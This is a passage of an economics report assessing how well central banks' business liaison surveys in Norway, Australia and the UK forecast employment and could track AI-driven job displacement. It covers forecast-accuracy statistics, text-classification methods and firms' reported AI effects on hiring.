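| Current quarter, Regional Network | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Current quarter, Statistics Norway's business tendency survey | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Current quarter, purchasing managers' index | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Next quarter, Regional Network | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Next quarter, Epinion's expectations survey | 0.71 | 0.22 |
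| Next quarter, Regional Network and Epinion | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The central bank's Regional Network predicted employment better than the business tendency survey and the purchasing managers' index, but those two cover only manufacturing and mining, so they were unlikely to track jobs in shops and offices. The survey company Epinion asks firms across more of the economy how they expect their workforce to change over the next 12 months. Its survey predicted next quarter's employment about as well as the network. Combining the two gave slightly better forecasts than using either alone, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

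The network also estimated current employment growth much better than equations based only on employment growth in earlier quarters. Brander and colleagues note that firms' expectations closely follow their recent experience, but the answers evidently contain information beyond the last published trend.

Brander and colleagues tested house prices and share prices only as predictors of output. From 2004 to 2016, the network's output scores had an adjusted R-squared of 0.70 for current-quarter growth in mainland GDP, compared with 0.64 for house and share prices together. For the next quarter, the figures were 0.61 and 0.56. When an equation included both sources, only the network's scores remained statistically significant. This is a stronger result than Burke and Nelson's for the Beige Book, which added little to financial indicators six months ahead. The two tests are not directly comparable,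 though, because Burke and Nelson predicted recessions rather than growth, and the Norwegian test did not include bond yields.

The evaluation supports the bank's conclusion that the network gives good forecasts of output and employment "one to two quarters ahead". Brander and colleagues tested the employment forecasts only for the quarter of the interview and the one after it, so the bank is probably counting from the last published accounts. They also tested each equation on the same quarters they had used to fit it. Garciga and Mitchell set a harder test for the Beige Book, using only the data available at each date.

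The apparent accuracy of firms' reports also depends on which official figures they are compared with. Brander and colleagues used the fifth published estimate for each quarter. The correlation between reported output growth and GDP growth was 0.81 with that estimate but only 0.52 with the final figures. They attribute the gap to larger quarterly swings in the accounts once Statistics Norway adds its detailed annual data. If the final figures are closer to the truth, firms' reports were less accurate than the headline results suggest. Brander and colleagues report no such comparison for employment.

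### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest errors in expected output came around the financial crisis. Between 2003 and 2009, firms' expectations missed GDP growth two quarters ahead by an average of 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.26 from 2010 to 2016. Much of the difference came from autumn 2008, when output was much weaker than contacts had expected one or two quarters earlier. Employment forecasts for the next quarter were also less accurate in the period that included the crisis, when a warning would have been most useful. Their average error was 0.32 points from 2006 to 2011, compared with 0.11 in the calmer years from 2012 to 2016, when firms predicted staffing very well.

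Investment plans were less reliable. They were consistently too low from 2006 to 2008 and then too high until the summer of 2012. The investment questions cover the next 12 months, and firms can easily revise a plan in that time. An employer's plan to replace staff with AI over the next year may be more like an investment plan than a three-month hiring plan, so it probably deserves less confidence than the employment results suggest.

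Contacts expected pay to rise by 2.4 per cent in 2016, in line with the national norm, but the official figure was 1.7 per cent. Employment had grown much more weakly in oil services, where pay is above average, than elsewhere, and this held down growth in average pay across the economy. The overall forecast could therefore have been too high even if every firm was right about its own pay rises. Brander and colleagues conclude that the network is "not well-suited to capturing structural effects of this kind".

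Displacement by AI would also change the mix of jobs. If new firms start with five employees where similar firms once started with ten, the network's surveys will not show the difference, because no existing contact has cut any jobs.

Small effects are hard to detect even among the contacts. If AI lowered employment growth by 0.1 percentage points a quarter, or about 0.4 per cent of jobs over a year, the quarterly effect would be less than half the typical forecasting error of 0.23 points. If the errors are independent from one quarter to the next, the average error would take about five years of data to shrink to half the size of the effect.

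### What individual questions add

Brander and colleagues used national totals, which may hide useful detail. Martinsen, Ravazzolo and Wulfsberg (2011), in *Forecasting macroeconomic variables using disaggregate survey data*, tested whether answers from particular regions and industries could improve forecasts of Norwegian GDP growth, inflation and unemployment. The data covered 11 questions, seven regions and ten sectors but less than a decade of quarterly interviews, so an ordinary regression on all the series would mostly fit chance patterns.

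They dealt with this in three steps:

1. They grouped the answers by region or by sector.
2. They used principal components analysis, the method Burke and Nelson applied to the Beige Book, to reduce each group to between one and four common factors.
3. They forecast each outcome from those factors and compared the errors with those of a benchmark that used only the outcome's own past values.

They also tried a simpler version, in which they averaged the questions into two blocks before extracting the factors. One block was mostly about activity and the other about employment, pay and prices.

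The factors worked best for GDP growth, which every version forecast well. The simpler version with two blocks was best for inflation. Unemployment was the hardest to forecast, and the survey beat the benchmark only when Martinsen and colleagues kept the individual questions separate. Averaging the answers on hiring, pay and prices apparently obscured the information useful for forecasting unemployment. This supports asking about staffing separately and analysing those answers on their own.

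Unemployment also depends on things an employer cannot see, such as how many people are looking for work. A survey of firms should therefore be better at predicting how many people they employ than at predicting unemployment, but Martinsen and colleagues did not test this.

Forecasts from the best single region or sector always beat a combination of forecasts weighted by past performance, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which region or sector to pick. The combinations still beat the benchmark in most cases, and Martinsen and colleagues recommend them as insurance against choosing badly. They cite a similar study by Hansson and Löf, whose factor models usually outperformed the alternatives. That study used the Swedish Business Tendency Survey to forecast GDP, so it is not evidence about jobs.

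### Would the method work elsewhere?

Scored answers avoid some of the problems of text-based indices. Every firm answers the same question about headcount in each interview, so the result does not depend on what else a report covers or how its writer words it. The scores are in percentages, so a central bank can compare them with official data from the start, without needing several past recessions to learn what a given reading means. General gloom like that in the Beige Book after 2021 should also affect a headcount figure less than it affects the tone of a paragraph.

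This last advantage is plausible but untested, because the 2017 evaluation ends before the pandemic. The questions have also changed slightly. The 2026 reports give expected growth for the current quarter and the next one, instead of growth over the past three months and expected growth over the next three. The accuracy figures for the old questions may still be a fair guide.

Norway's size may also have helped. In a small economy, 1,500 contacts can include many of the largest employers, and the 2026 lists include the retailer Coop and the aluminium producer Hydro. Their decisions make up part of the national total that the bank is trying to predict. A network of the same size in the United States would cover a much smaller share of jobs. Keeping the same contacts for years makes answers easier to compare over time, but firms that fail drop out and new ones take time to join. The 44 quarters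 include one financial crisis and one oil downturn, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of job loss.

### What contacts have said about AI

In early 2025, IT firms in the network expected to grow because customers wanted help adopting AI, according to Norges Bank's *Regional Network 1/2025* (2025). By the end of the year, the bank was asking all its contacts about AI. In *Regional Network 4/2025* (2025), the vast majority said they used it, and almost half said this had created a need for new skills. The net effect on turnover and profitability appeared positive, while AI also appeared "to dampen the need for labour".

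In his speech *How can AI affect monetary policy?*, Ole Christian Bech-Moen (2026), the bank's executive director of monetary policy, interpreted the same answers cautiously. According to his speaking notes, AI's contribution was still modest for many firms, and the clearest message was the need for new skills.

In Norges Bank's *Regional Network 1/2026* (2026), contacts described the effect of AI on their demand for labour in 2025 as fairly neutral, but expected it to reduce that demand in 2026, particularly at large firms. Demand for entry-level employees was falling the most. The previous report, from December, had described a dampening effect in 2025, which does not quite match the later account. Neither report gives percentages for the answers about labour, so it is hard to tell whether firms changed their minds or the bank summarised similar answers differently.

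In the December round, Norges Bank also asked contacts how their customers' use of AI affected demand for their products. Most saw no effect. By June 2026, some consultancies were reporting that AI had reduced their clients' need for them, according to Norges Bank's *Regional Network 2/2026* (2026). A consultancy in this position may cut staff without automating any of its own work, and an interviewer who asked only about the firm's own use of AI would miss the cause.

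The regular scores changed little over the same period.

| Interviews | Expected employment growth, current quarter | Expected employment growth, next quarter | Contacts short of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22% |
| February–March 2026 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| April–May 2026 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |

The share of contacts short of labour fell, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Venter produksjonsvekst* reported a further fall in September. AI could be part of the reason, since some contacts said in June that digital solutions had slightly reduced their need for employees. But the bank asks about labour shortages only if a firm is at full capacity, so the share also falls when demand is weak. At the same time, contacts were reporting hesitant customers and little construction work.

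The network's contacts also use AI more than Norwegian firms in general. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i norsk næringsliv*, from the employers' confederation NHO, reports a 2025 survey in which 55 per cent of firms said they used AI. The two surveys may define use differently, but a statement about "most contacts" probably overstates AI's effect on hiring across the country.

Official figures do not clearly show whether the forecast for 2026 was right. In March, Norges Bank noted that unemployment was slightly lower than it had projected, even though contacts were finding it easier to recruit. By September, unemployment in the labour force survey had reached a 15-month high, according to dpa-AFX's *Norway Jobless Rate Climbs To 15-month High* (2026). That would fit a lead time of about six months. But registered unemployment, including jobseekers on labour market programmes, was stable at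 2.6 per cent in the same month, according to *Stabil arbeidsledighet i september*, from the Norwegian labour and welfare administration (NAV). Neither measure isolates entry-level hiring at large firms, where contacts expected AI to have the greatest effect. Norges Bank could check that forecast by asking the same firms in early 2027 how many junior posts they had left unfilled, and comparing the answers with what each firm had said a year earlier.

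## Australia's liaison notes and wage forecasts

The Reserve Bank of Australia keeps detailed notes of its interviews with firms, so its staff can look up what firms said about a single subject and count how often it came up. By contrast, the Beige Book's tone mixes hiring with everything else its contacts discuss, and Norway's scores measure planned staff cuts but not the reasons for them. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* describes the software the bank built for this in late 2022, which covers about 22,000 interviews. The bank's researchers also tested whether measures drawn from the notes improve estimates of wage growth. They did not run the same test for employment, so their results are only indirect evidence about job losses.

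### From an interview note to numbers

After each interview, staff write a summary from a template, and a colleague who also attended edits it. They finish about a third of the summaries within two days and most within a week. Every night the software collects new summaries, splits them into paragraphs and stores each one with the firm's industry, location and headcount. An analyst can then find, for example, every paragraph about hiring from interviews with builders in New South Wales. The researchers advise caution with material from before 2008.

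Suppose staff interview a freight company and write this invented note:

1. Headcount fell by 3 per cent over the past year because the firm did not replace people who left its invoicing team.
2. The firm now processes invoices with AI. It expects to hire fewer graduates next year, but the timing is uncertain.
3. Wages rose by 4 per cent over the past year. The firm expects them to rise by 3 per cent next year.
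4. Demand from retail customers was steady.

The software might record the following. The tone scores are invented too.

| Paragraph | Topics | Tone | Uncertainty words | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employment | −0.9 | 0 | −3% |
| 2 | Employment | −0.6 | 1 | None |
| 3 | Wages, labour costs | +0.9 | 0 | +3.5% |
| 4 | Demand | 0.0 | 0 | None |

The software can assign topics in two ways. In the first, an analyst lists keywords such as "headcount", "hire" and "staff", and a program trained on the bank's own notes suggests other words that occur in similar contexts. In the second, a language model called BART-large-MNLI estimates the probability that a paragraph is about each of 14 topics. It scores each topic separately, so paragraph 3 can count towards both wages and labour costs. The software attaches a topic when its probability exceeds a threshold the analyst sets.

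The share of a note that deals with a topic is its topic exposure:

$$\text{Topic exposure} = \frac{\text{paragraphs on the topic}}{\text{all paragraphs in the note}}$$

The freight company's note scores 2/4, or 0.5, for employment. The keyword version divides the number of matching words by the total number of words. The bank then averages the scores across all interviews in a month or quarter, which gives a short note the same weight as a long one.

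The 14 topics include employment, wages and climate change, but not AI. Adding a topic is easy, since the model can classify the whole archive in about two and a half hours. A keyword search for "AI" would be even faster, but in this note it would find only paragraph 2 and miss paragraph 1, which describes the jobs already lost.

The software measures tone by scoring whole paragraphs from −1 to +1 with a version of FinBERT, the model behind the Cleveland Fed's index. The people who labelled the model's training examples judged how each piece of news might affect a company's share price, so it tends to score higher wage growth as positive. It could also score a profitable staff cut as positive, so an improving tone in paragraphs about AI would not show that workers were doing better.

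The uncertainty measure is the share of words that appear on a list of 83 terms. The example has one such word out of 70, or 1.4 per cent. The index peaked in the global financial crisis, around the hung parliament of 2010, early in the pandemic and after the first interest rate rise of 2022. Its correlation with two other Australian uncertainty indexes is about 0.4.

To extract figures, the software takes four steps:

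1. It keeps paragraphs that contain a relevant word, such as "prices", along with a number and "per cent".
2. A language model picks out the phrase that gives the rate of change.
3. Another model decides whether the change was a rise, a fall or neither, which sets the sign.
4. The software drops the highest and lowest tenth of the figures for each year, because some of them are errors.

The researchers have used this method for prices and wages. The −3 per cent in the table is based on the assumption that the bank extends the method to headcount, which would raise some problems. The 3.5 per cent for wages averages last year's rise and next year's expected one, because the researchers found no useful way to separate the two, but an early-warning system has to separate planned cuts from completed ones. Step 4 would also exclude a firm that had halved its workforce. If a manager said only that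 two posts were staying empty, there would be no percentage to extract.

### Checks against human readers

To check the topic labels, three of the bank's experts read 600 paragraphs and decided which were about wages or labour. The researchers included many paragraphs that were likely to be about these topics, then reweighted the results to represent the whole archive. Precision is the share of a method's selected paragraphs that are about the topic, and recall is the share of all paragraphs about the topic that the method selects.

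| Compared with the experts' consensus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Keywords | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Language model | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The language model wrongly selected fewer paragraphs than the keywords did, but it missed 27 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 3 per cent for the keywords. A bank looking for early signs of something unusual might prefer the keywords and have someone read the extra false matches.

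Wages are an easy topic to recognise. In a smaller check, the researchers read ten paragraphs for each topic that the model had confidently assigned to it. The assignment was correct for all ten wage paragraphs, compared with seven for employment, five for costs and three for financing conditions. The sample is tiny, but the employment result suggests that accuracy on wages may not carry over to hiring.

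The software's quarterly averages of extracted wage growth closely tracked the figures staff had recorded by hand for two decades, with a correlation of 0.92. But its figures for individual interviews were off by an average of 0.5 percentage points, a large error when a typical pay rise is 3 or 4 per cent.

The extracted price figures also tended to move before the scores that staff assigned. The researchers suggest that staff may hesitate to score a turning point, but the extracted figures also moved earlier because they include firms' expectations. If hesitation is part of the reason, a bank should keep firms' original numbers as well as its staff's scores.

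### The wage forecasts

In the forecasting test, the researchers tried to estimate quarterly growth in Australia's official private-sector wage price index around the end of the quarter. The index comes out seven to eight weeks after the quarter ends, so a successful nowcast would give policymakers several weeks of lead time. It would not show that firms anticipate changes three to nine months ahead, as Musalem suggested they do.

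The benchmark was a Phillips curve, a model that relates wage growth to spare capacity in the economy:

$$\Delta W_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta W_{t-1} + \beta_2 U_{t-1} + \beta_3 V_{t-1} + \beta_4 \pi^e_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $\Delta W_t$ is wage growth in quarter $t$, and $U$ is the gap between the unemployment rate and the rate the bank considers consistent with stable inflation. $V$ is a similar gap for underutilisation, which also counts people who want more hours. $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, and $e_t$ is the error. All the inputs come from the previous quarter because newer figures are not yet available.

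The researchers then added 22 measures from the liaison program and their values from the previous quarter, bringing the total to 48 predictors. The first nowcast was based on only 36 quarters of data, a problem much like the one Martinsen and colleagues faced in Norway. Before the pandemic, an ordinary regression using all 48 predictors had a typical error about 35 times the benchmark's.

They dealt with this by penalising large coefficients. One such method, the lasso, chooses the coefficients that minimise

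$$\sum_t e_t^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

With a larger $\lambda$, the lasso penalises coefficients more heavily and sets many of them to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the squared coefficients instead, which shrinks them but keeps every predictor. The elastic net combines the two penalties. The researchers made 39 nowcasts, from March 2015 to September 2024, and re-estimated each model every quarter using only earlier data.

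The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points of quarterly wage growth.

| Method | 2015–2019 | 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Phillips curve with lasso | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Phillips curve and liaison measures with lasso | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| The bank's published nowcast | 0.069 | 0.133 |

Over the full period, the lasso with liaison measures reduced the error by 20 per cent. About three-quarters of that gain came from the liaison measures and the rest from the lasso's penalty. Before the pandemic, the error fell by 38 per cent, but nearly all of that gain came from applying the penalty to the old model. With ridge regression or the elastic net, adding the liaison measures made the pre-pandemic nowcasts slightly worse. The interviews therefore helped mainly after the pandemic began, when the economy was changing quickly.

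In the year to September 2022, for example, the Phillips curve model forecast wage growth of 2.7 per cent, but wages grew by 3.4 per cent. Firms had been telling the bank about staff shortages that the model did not capture well. Including their reports would have cut the error from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2.

The bank's published nowcast, which senior staff adjust using their judgement, was still the most accurate over the full period. It comes out about a month later than the model's, so staff have more information. The staff's advantage in accuracy came entirely from the first half of 2020, when the pandemic began and past data offered little guidance. The models also have no past data on displacement by AI, which is a reason to keep people reading the notes.

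The language models also gave the test a small unfair advantage, because they weren't available in 2015. The gains were slightly smaller with keyword measures alone.

### A few useful predictors

Only seven predictors appeared in more than half of the lasso's nowcasts, and about 40 per cent of the candidates never appeared. The staff's score for expected wage growth and the wage figures quoted by firms, both hand-recorded and extracted, appeared in every nowcast, and the share of discussion about labour appeared in almost every one. Most of the signal from liaison therefore came from asking firms directly about wage growth, the variable the bank wanted to predict.

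The other measures may still have been useful, because when two predictors are closely related, the lasso may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Ridge regression, which keeps all the predictors, did just as well over the full period, although it had to shrink the coefficients heavily after the pandemic began.

The result suggests that asking every firm directly about posts it has left unfilled would be a better way to track AI's effect on jobs than searching general conversation. Researchers also had years of official data to check which wage measures worked, but they have no comparable history for a count of AI mentions.

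### Mentions and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of firms for which something is true. It can change independently of topic frequency, which is how much of the firms' talk about that subject ends up in the notes.

A hypothetical bank interviews 100 firms in each of two rounds. In both rounds, ten of the firms have left posts empty because of AI. Interviewers don't ask about AI in the first round, and four of the ten bring it up. By the second round, AI is constantly in the news and interviewers ask every firm about it. All ten now report the empty posts, and another 60 firms say AI has not affected their staffing. The number of firms mentioning AI rises from four to 70, while the share leaving posts empty because of it stays at 10 per cent.

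The bank's researchers argue that contacts do most of the talking and largely decide how long to spend on a topic. That argument is reasonable for the core questions, which have hardly changed in two decades, but less reassuring for AI because the bank has started asking about it. Between June and August 2025, its staff asked 105 firms about technology, including the effect of AI on headcount. If those answers went into the ordinary notes, mentions of AI would have jumped in those months because of the bank's own questions.

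Rare topics are also harder to classify accurately. Suppose a method finds 73 per cent of relevant paragraphs and wrongly selects 3 in every 1,000 irrelevant ones. If 900 out of 10,000 paragraphs are about wages, it will select 657 correctly and 27 wrongly, so 96 per cent of its selections will be correct. If only 20 are about AI replacing staff, it will select about 15 correctly and 30 wrongly. Two-thirds of its selections will then be wrong, even though its error rates are the same.

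A count of mentions can still help a bank decide what to investigate. The share of discussion about wages, for example, rose before official wage growth rebounded after the pandemic. But to estimate how many firms are affected, a bank needs to ask every firm it contacts the same question and record the "no" answers, which a coding scheme for AI reports can require.

### What Australian firms have said about AI

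In that 2025 survey, about half the firms expected AI to reduce their headcount slightly over the next three years, all else equal, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025). They planned to reduce it through attrition, less hiring and redundancies, and thought the effect might take three to five years to peak. Two-thirds had adopted AI in some form, but nearly 40 per cent of all the firms were making only minimal use of it. Up to the time of the survey, firms had mostly moved staff displaced by technology into other roles. The jobs they most often said were at risk included bookkeeping, clerical support, contact centres and junior professional roles.

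Because the bank asked firms to answer "all else equal", ignoring growth in their business, a firm that expected AI to eliminate ten jobs and new customers to create 20 would still have reported a reduction. The sample was also unrepresentative of the economy. Manufacturers made up 22 per cent of it but account for 6 per cent of Australian employment, and more than a third of the firms had at least 2,000 employees.

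The bank's regular summaries have put less emphasis on AI. The Reserve Bank of Australia's August *Insights from Liaison* (2025) described firms trying to do "more with less" and, in some cases, planning to use more technology instead of hiring. The February *Insights from Liaison* (2026) reported that about 52 per cent of firms expected stable headcount, up from 43 per cent, but mentioned AI only in connection with investment. In the August *Insights from Liaison* (2026), AI was still not a widely reported reason for headcount reductions.

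In a November 2026 speech, the bank's Assistant Governor, Sarah Hunter, said that AI had not yet affected headcount at most of the bank's contacts and that they did not expect it to over the next year. She also described tentative signs of weaker job advertising in occupations more exposed to AI, in remarks quoted in MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026). In *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, a staff note the bank published the same week, Major (2026) recommends considering such signs alongside liaison evidence, since other economic changes could also explain them.

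The Australian Bureau of Statistics has published figures that come closer to measuring how common these effects are. In August 2026, 4 per cent of businesses said AI had reduced their job vacancies and 82 per cent reported no impact, according to Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026). The share reporting a reduction was highest in information media and telecommunications, at 16 per cent. Across all businesses, 8 per cent expected AI to reduce their vacancies over the next 12 months and 1 per cent expected an increase.

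The bank asked mostly large firms about headcount over three years with everything else unchanged, while the bureau asked businesses about vacancies over one year, so 8 per cent and the earlier "about half" could both be right. The 4 per cent is a share of businesses, not jobs, and one large employer can cut more posts than hundreds of small ones.

The bureau's figure also shows how hard it would be to follow AI's effects through liaison alone. If 4 per cent of the bank's contacts were affected, it would interview about three affected contacts a month, out of 75 or so. Even if the contacts were a random sample, the bank would interview six or more by chance in about one month in 12, so it could not be confident from a single month that the share had doubled.

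The August 2026 summary also suggests that a question about headcount reductions may be too narrow. Most firms saw AI as a way to increase revenue without a matching rise in costs. A firm that used AI to grow by 10 per cent without hiring anyone could truthfully report no job cuts, even if that growth would once have required more staff.

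## The Bank of England's Agents and the UK hiring slowdown

UK employers cut back on hiring in 2025 and 2026, and they had several reasons to do so. The minimum wage and the tax employers pay on wages both rose in April 2025, customers were cautious, and AI could do a growing share of routine office work. Firms told the Bank of England about all of these, which makes the UK a useful test of whether business contact surveys can separate AI's effect on hiring from other causes.

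### The Agents and the Decision Maker Panel

The Bank of England's Agents work from twelve regional offices. According to *The Agencies and One Bank* (2015), the Bank's representatives around the country have reported on the economy in some form since 1930. The Agents talked to 700 or more businesses in each round, according to the Bank's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2021), and there are now eight rounds a year. They also send out questionnaires on particular topics and hold separate discussions with households and charities.

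Ellis and Pike (2005) explained in *Introducing the Agents' scores* that the Agents try to speak to a mix of firms balanced by industry, region and size. But the firms change every month, and the Agents give large firms more weight using judgement rather than a formula.

The Bank also runs the Decision Maker Panel, a survey of chief financial officers, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham. It designed the panel to represent UK businesses and weights the answers by employment. Around 15,000 firms have taken part over 110 monthly rounds, according to conference slides from the Decision Maker Panel (2025). The November 2025 round had 2,142 responses, according to the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025).

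The Panel asks for numbers. Each firm states how many people it employs now and how many it employed a year ago. It then gives five possible figures for a year from now, from lowest to highest, with a probability for each. Suppose a firm with 200 employees gives the following answers:

| Scenario | Employees | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 180 | 10% |
| Low | 190 | 20% |
| Middle | 200 | 40% |
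| High | 205 | 20% |
| Highest | 210 | 10% |

Multiplying each figure by its probability and adding the results gives 198, so the firm expects its headcount to shrink by 1 per cent. The firm might describe this to an Agent as "broadly flat".

The Panel is better for estimating how many firms are cutting staff and by how much, while the Agents can ask managers why they are cutting and follow up on vague answers.

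### How well the Agents' scores track employment

There is little published evidence on how well the Agents' scores match official figures. Ellis and Pike compared the Agents' employment score with growth in private sector jobs from 1997 to 2005 and found a correlation of 0.71. The match was closest within the same quarter, so the score did not lead the official figures, although the Bank had it sooner. But until 2005, the score described firms' current staffing, not their plans. A combined score had a correlation of 0.60 with private sector output, but for construction output the correlation was about zero.

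Dwyer (2008), in *The Agents' scores*, reviewed the scores' first ten years and found that some captured major turning points in activity. Some also helped to predict revisions to official data.

The most relevant test uses scores that the Agents have given to individual firms since 2007. *The Agents' company visit scores* (Relleen, Copple and colleagues, 2013) averaged the scores from nearly 17,000 visits and compared them with official figures. The Agents had asked firms what they expected a year ahead, but the answers predicted the next quarter much better.

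| What firms expected | Correlation with official growth one quarter later | Correlation one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Pay | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Turnover | 0.91 | −0.32 |

Relleen and colleagues suggest that firms can judge the near future well, partly from recent orders, but cannot foresee shocks a year away. If so, a firm's statement that AI will reduce its headcount "over the next twelve months" may be a better guide to the coming quarter than to the end of that period.

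These correlations probably look stronger than they are. The scores covered only about five years, a period dominated by one financial crisis. Each quarterly score measured growth over a year, so neighbouring observations covered mostly the same months. Without the overlap, Relleen and colleagues would have had five observations. Large firms were overrepresented, and firms that failed dropped out.

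The Agents have sometimes picked up a specific change in behaviour early. Before the UK left the European Union, they reported that firms were stockpiling goods some time before official data showed it, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). But one success is little evidence of how often such reports are right. All three studies of the scores predate the 2021 change in scoring method. The Norwegian evaluation is better evidence that firms can predict their own staffing a quarter ahead.

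### What firms told the Agents about AI

In autumn 2023 the Agents surveyed their contacts about investment. Almost 30 per cent had made significant new investments in AI over the previous year, and more than 40 per cent planned to do so. Of those that had invested, 14 per cent had seen an immediate gain in productivity, and 48 per cent expected a gain within two to three years.

The Bank of England's *How will increasing business use of artificial intelligence (AI) affect UK labour demand?* (2024) reported the survey alongside interviews, and only the interviews covered jobs. Few firms expected AI to significantly reduce their need for staff in the near future. Many were still preparing their data and IT systems, and people still had to check what AI produced. Some had already moved routine back-office work to Eastern Europe or Asia, so automating it might not eliminate any UK jobs.

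In autumn 2023, firms expected AI to raise productivity in two to three years, and they started to report effects on hiring before autumn 2026. Their forecast of the timing was therefore reasonable, but a firm can use higher productivity to grow as well as to employ fewer people.

By the end of 2025, more firms were relying on attrition. The Bank of England's December *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025) reported that firms were using technology, including AI, to reduce the need for headcount growth. But it attributed the increase in unfilled posts to greater caution, with firms waiting to see whether they could manage without the person who had left. If the remaining staff later used AI to cover the work, a manager might say the post was unfilled because of AI, even though the firm had first left it open out of caution.

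The February 2026 *Agents' summary of business conditions* again reported that firms were reducing headcount mainly through attrition and putting more emphasis on automation and AI. More than a third of the firms the Agents had recently visited had already made all the cuts they wanted.

The March *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) reported that most firms could not say how much time AI saved. Those that could usually estimated 5 to 20 per cent for specific tasks, and as much as 70 per cent for highly automatable ones. The effect on staffing would be smaller. If a task takes up a quarter of a clerk's week and AI saves 20 per cent of that time, the firm saves 5 per cent of the clerk's working time, so it would need 20 such clerks to save one full post.

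The same edition reported that some large professional services firms needed fewer graduates and other early-career recruits, because the firms wanted to cut costs and had less routine work to give them. In the April *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026), large firms described junior staff as particularly expensive. But some business services firms had been planning to hire, including to build up their AI capacity.

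The July *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) reviewed the year's conversations about AI. Firms needed fewer people for some entry-level work, such as preparing documents and processing invoices, and several professional services firms had cut graduate recruitment. AI had also led to more "inauthentic job applications". This makes it harder to interpret the Agents' reports of more applicants per job, since some of the increase may come from people using AI to apply for more jobs.

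The September *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) found limited evidence of broad job cuts due to AI. The latest edition, from October 2026, described AI's effects on the labour market as "becoming more evident". Firms were replacing fewer leavers, recruiting more slowly and taking on fewer trainees, but the Agents still saw limited evidence that AI was reducing employment.

Those two findings are compatible if firms are hiring more people for other roles, and the Agents did report growing demand for technical staff and people who can use AI. But a firm that never replaces its leavers will shrink even if it makes no one redundant. The summaries give no count of the firms affected, so readers cannot tell how many firms "several" means.

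### Tax, the minimum wage and weak demand

In April 2025 the government raised the rate of employer National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages, from 13.8 to 15 per cent. It also lowered the annual pay at which employers start paying the tax from £9,100 to £5,000. For an employee earning £25,000, the employer's annual bill rose from about £2,194 to £3,000, before any reliefs. That increase is 3.2 per cent of salary, compared with 2.0 per cent for an employee earning £60,000.

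In the same month, the National Living Wage, the minimum for workers aged 21 and over, rose by 6.7 per cent to £12.21 an hour. Minimum rates for younger workers rose by more. Both changes added proportionally more to the cost of low-paid staff, many of whom are young or new to work. These changes could therefore also reduce entry-level hiring, so a fall in such hiring is not a distinctive sign of AI.

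The Agents named several causes in nearly every edition.

| Edition | Employment intentions | Main reasons for limiting headcount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Slightly negative | Uncertainty about the Budget and Christmas, labour costs, planned employment law, technology including AI |
| February 2026 | Slightly negative | Weak demand, labour costs, planned employment law, automation and AI |
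| March 2026 | Slightly negative | Weak demand, labour costs, automation |
| April 2026 | Broadly flat | Weak demand, labour costs and digitalisation, mainly in consumer services |
| July 2026 | Broadly flat | Weak demand, labour costs, automation |
| September 2026 | Broadly flat | Mainly weak demand and labour costs |
| October 2026 | Moderately positive | Weak demand, labour costs, employment law, automation and AI |

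Differences between industries help to separate these causes. In both February and October 2026, the Agents found that business services firms had stronger hiring plans than consumer-facing firms such as shops and restaurants, which employ many low-paid workers and were short of customers. If AI were the main cause of the overall slowdown, hiring plans should have been weakest in business services, where firms use it for legal research, coding and administration. This suggests that AI was not the main cause, though it could still have had a large effect on junior jobs within business services that was hidden by growth elsewhere in the industry.

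The causes can also interact. The Agents reported in July that rising costs were pushing some firms to adopt AI faster. If a firm automates its invoicing because the tax rise made clerks more expensive, both the tax rise and AI caused the job loss. Without the tax rise, the firm might have waited another two years, and without AI it might have raised its prices instead. A survey can't neatly divide that loss between the two causes.

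Relleen and colleagues found another reason why job cuts may follow a shock. Firms tended to leave their headcount alone when their profits barely changed, perhaps because hiring and dismissing people is expensive. A firm might therefore keep some staff for a year or more after it has the software to do without them, until a tax rise prompts it to cut their jobs.

### What the Panel found about the tax

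Between August and October 2025, the Panel asked firms how they had responded to the rise in National Insurance. They could choose several answers and were supposed to compare their actions with what would otherwise have happened. The Panel had asked a similar question between November 2024 and January 2025, after the government announced the rise but before it took effect.

| Response to the tax rise | Expected | Reported |
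|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% |

Firms were fairly good at predicting whether they would cut staff and much worse at predicting what they would do about wages. But in the Agents' own questionnaire, reported in the February 2026 summary, more firms said they had reduced headcount than had planned to a year earlier. That questionnaire also covered the minimum wage and other policies, which may explain part of the difference. Neither comparison shows whether the firms that planned cuts were the ones that made them.

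The Bank then compared employment growth at firms that said they had cut staff because of the tax with growth at other firms. In the year to autumn 2025, employment fell by 4.5 per cent in the first group and rose by 2.1 per cent in the second, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. A year earlier, the gap had been 2.9 points. The Bank concluded that the tax was an important reason for the slowdown in employment, though perhaps not the only reason for the difference between the groups.

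A rough calculation suggests that the wider gap lowered total employment growth by about 1.6 percentage points. If the first group accounts for 44 per cent of employment, the two groups' growth rates combine to a fall of about 0.8 per cent, close to the 0.7 per cent fall that the Panel reported overall. Had the gap stayed at 2.9 points, with the second group still growing by 2.1 per cent, total employment would have risen by about 0.8 per cent.

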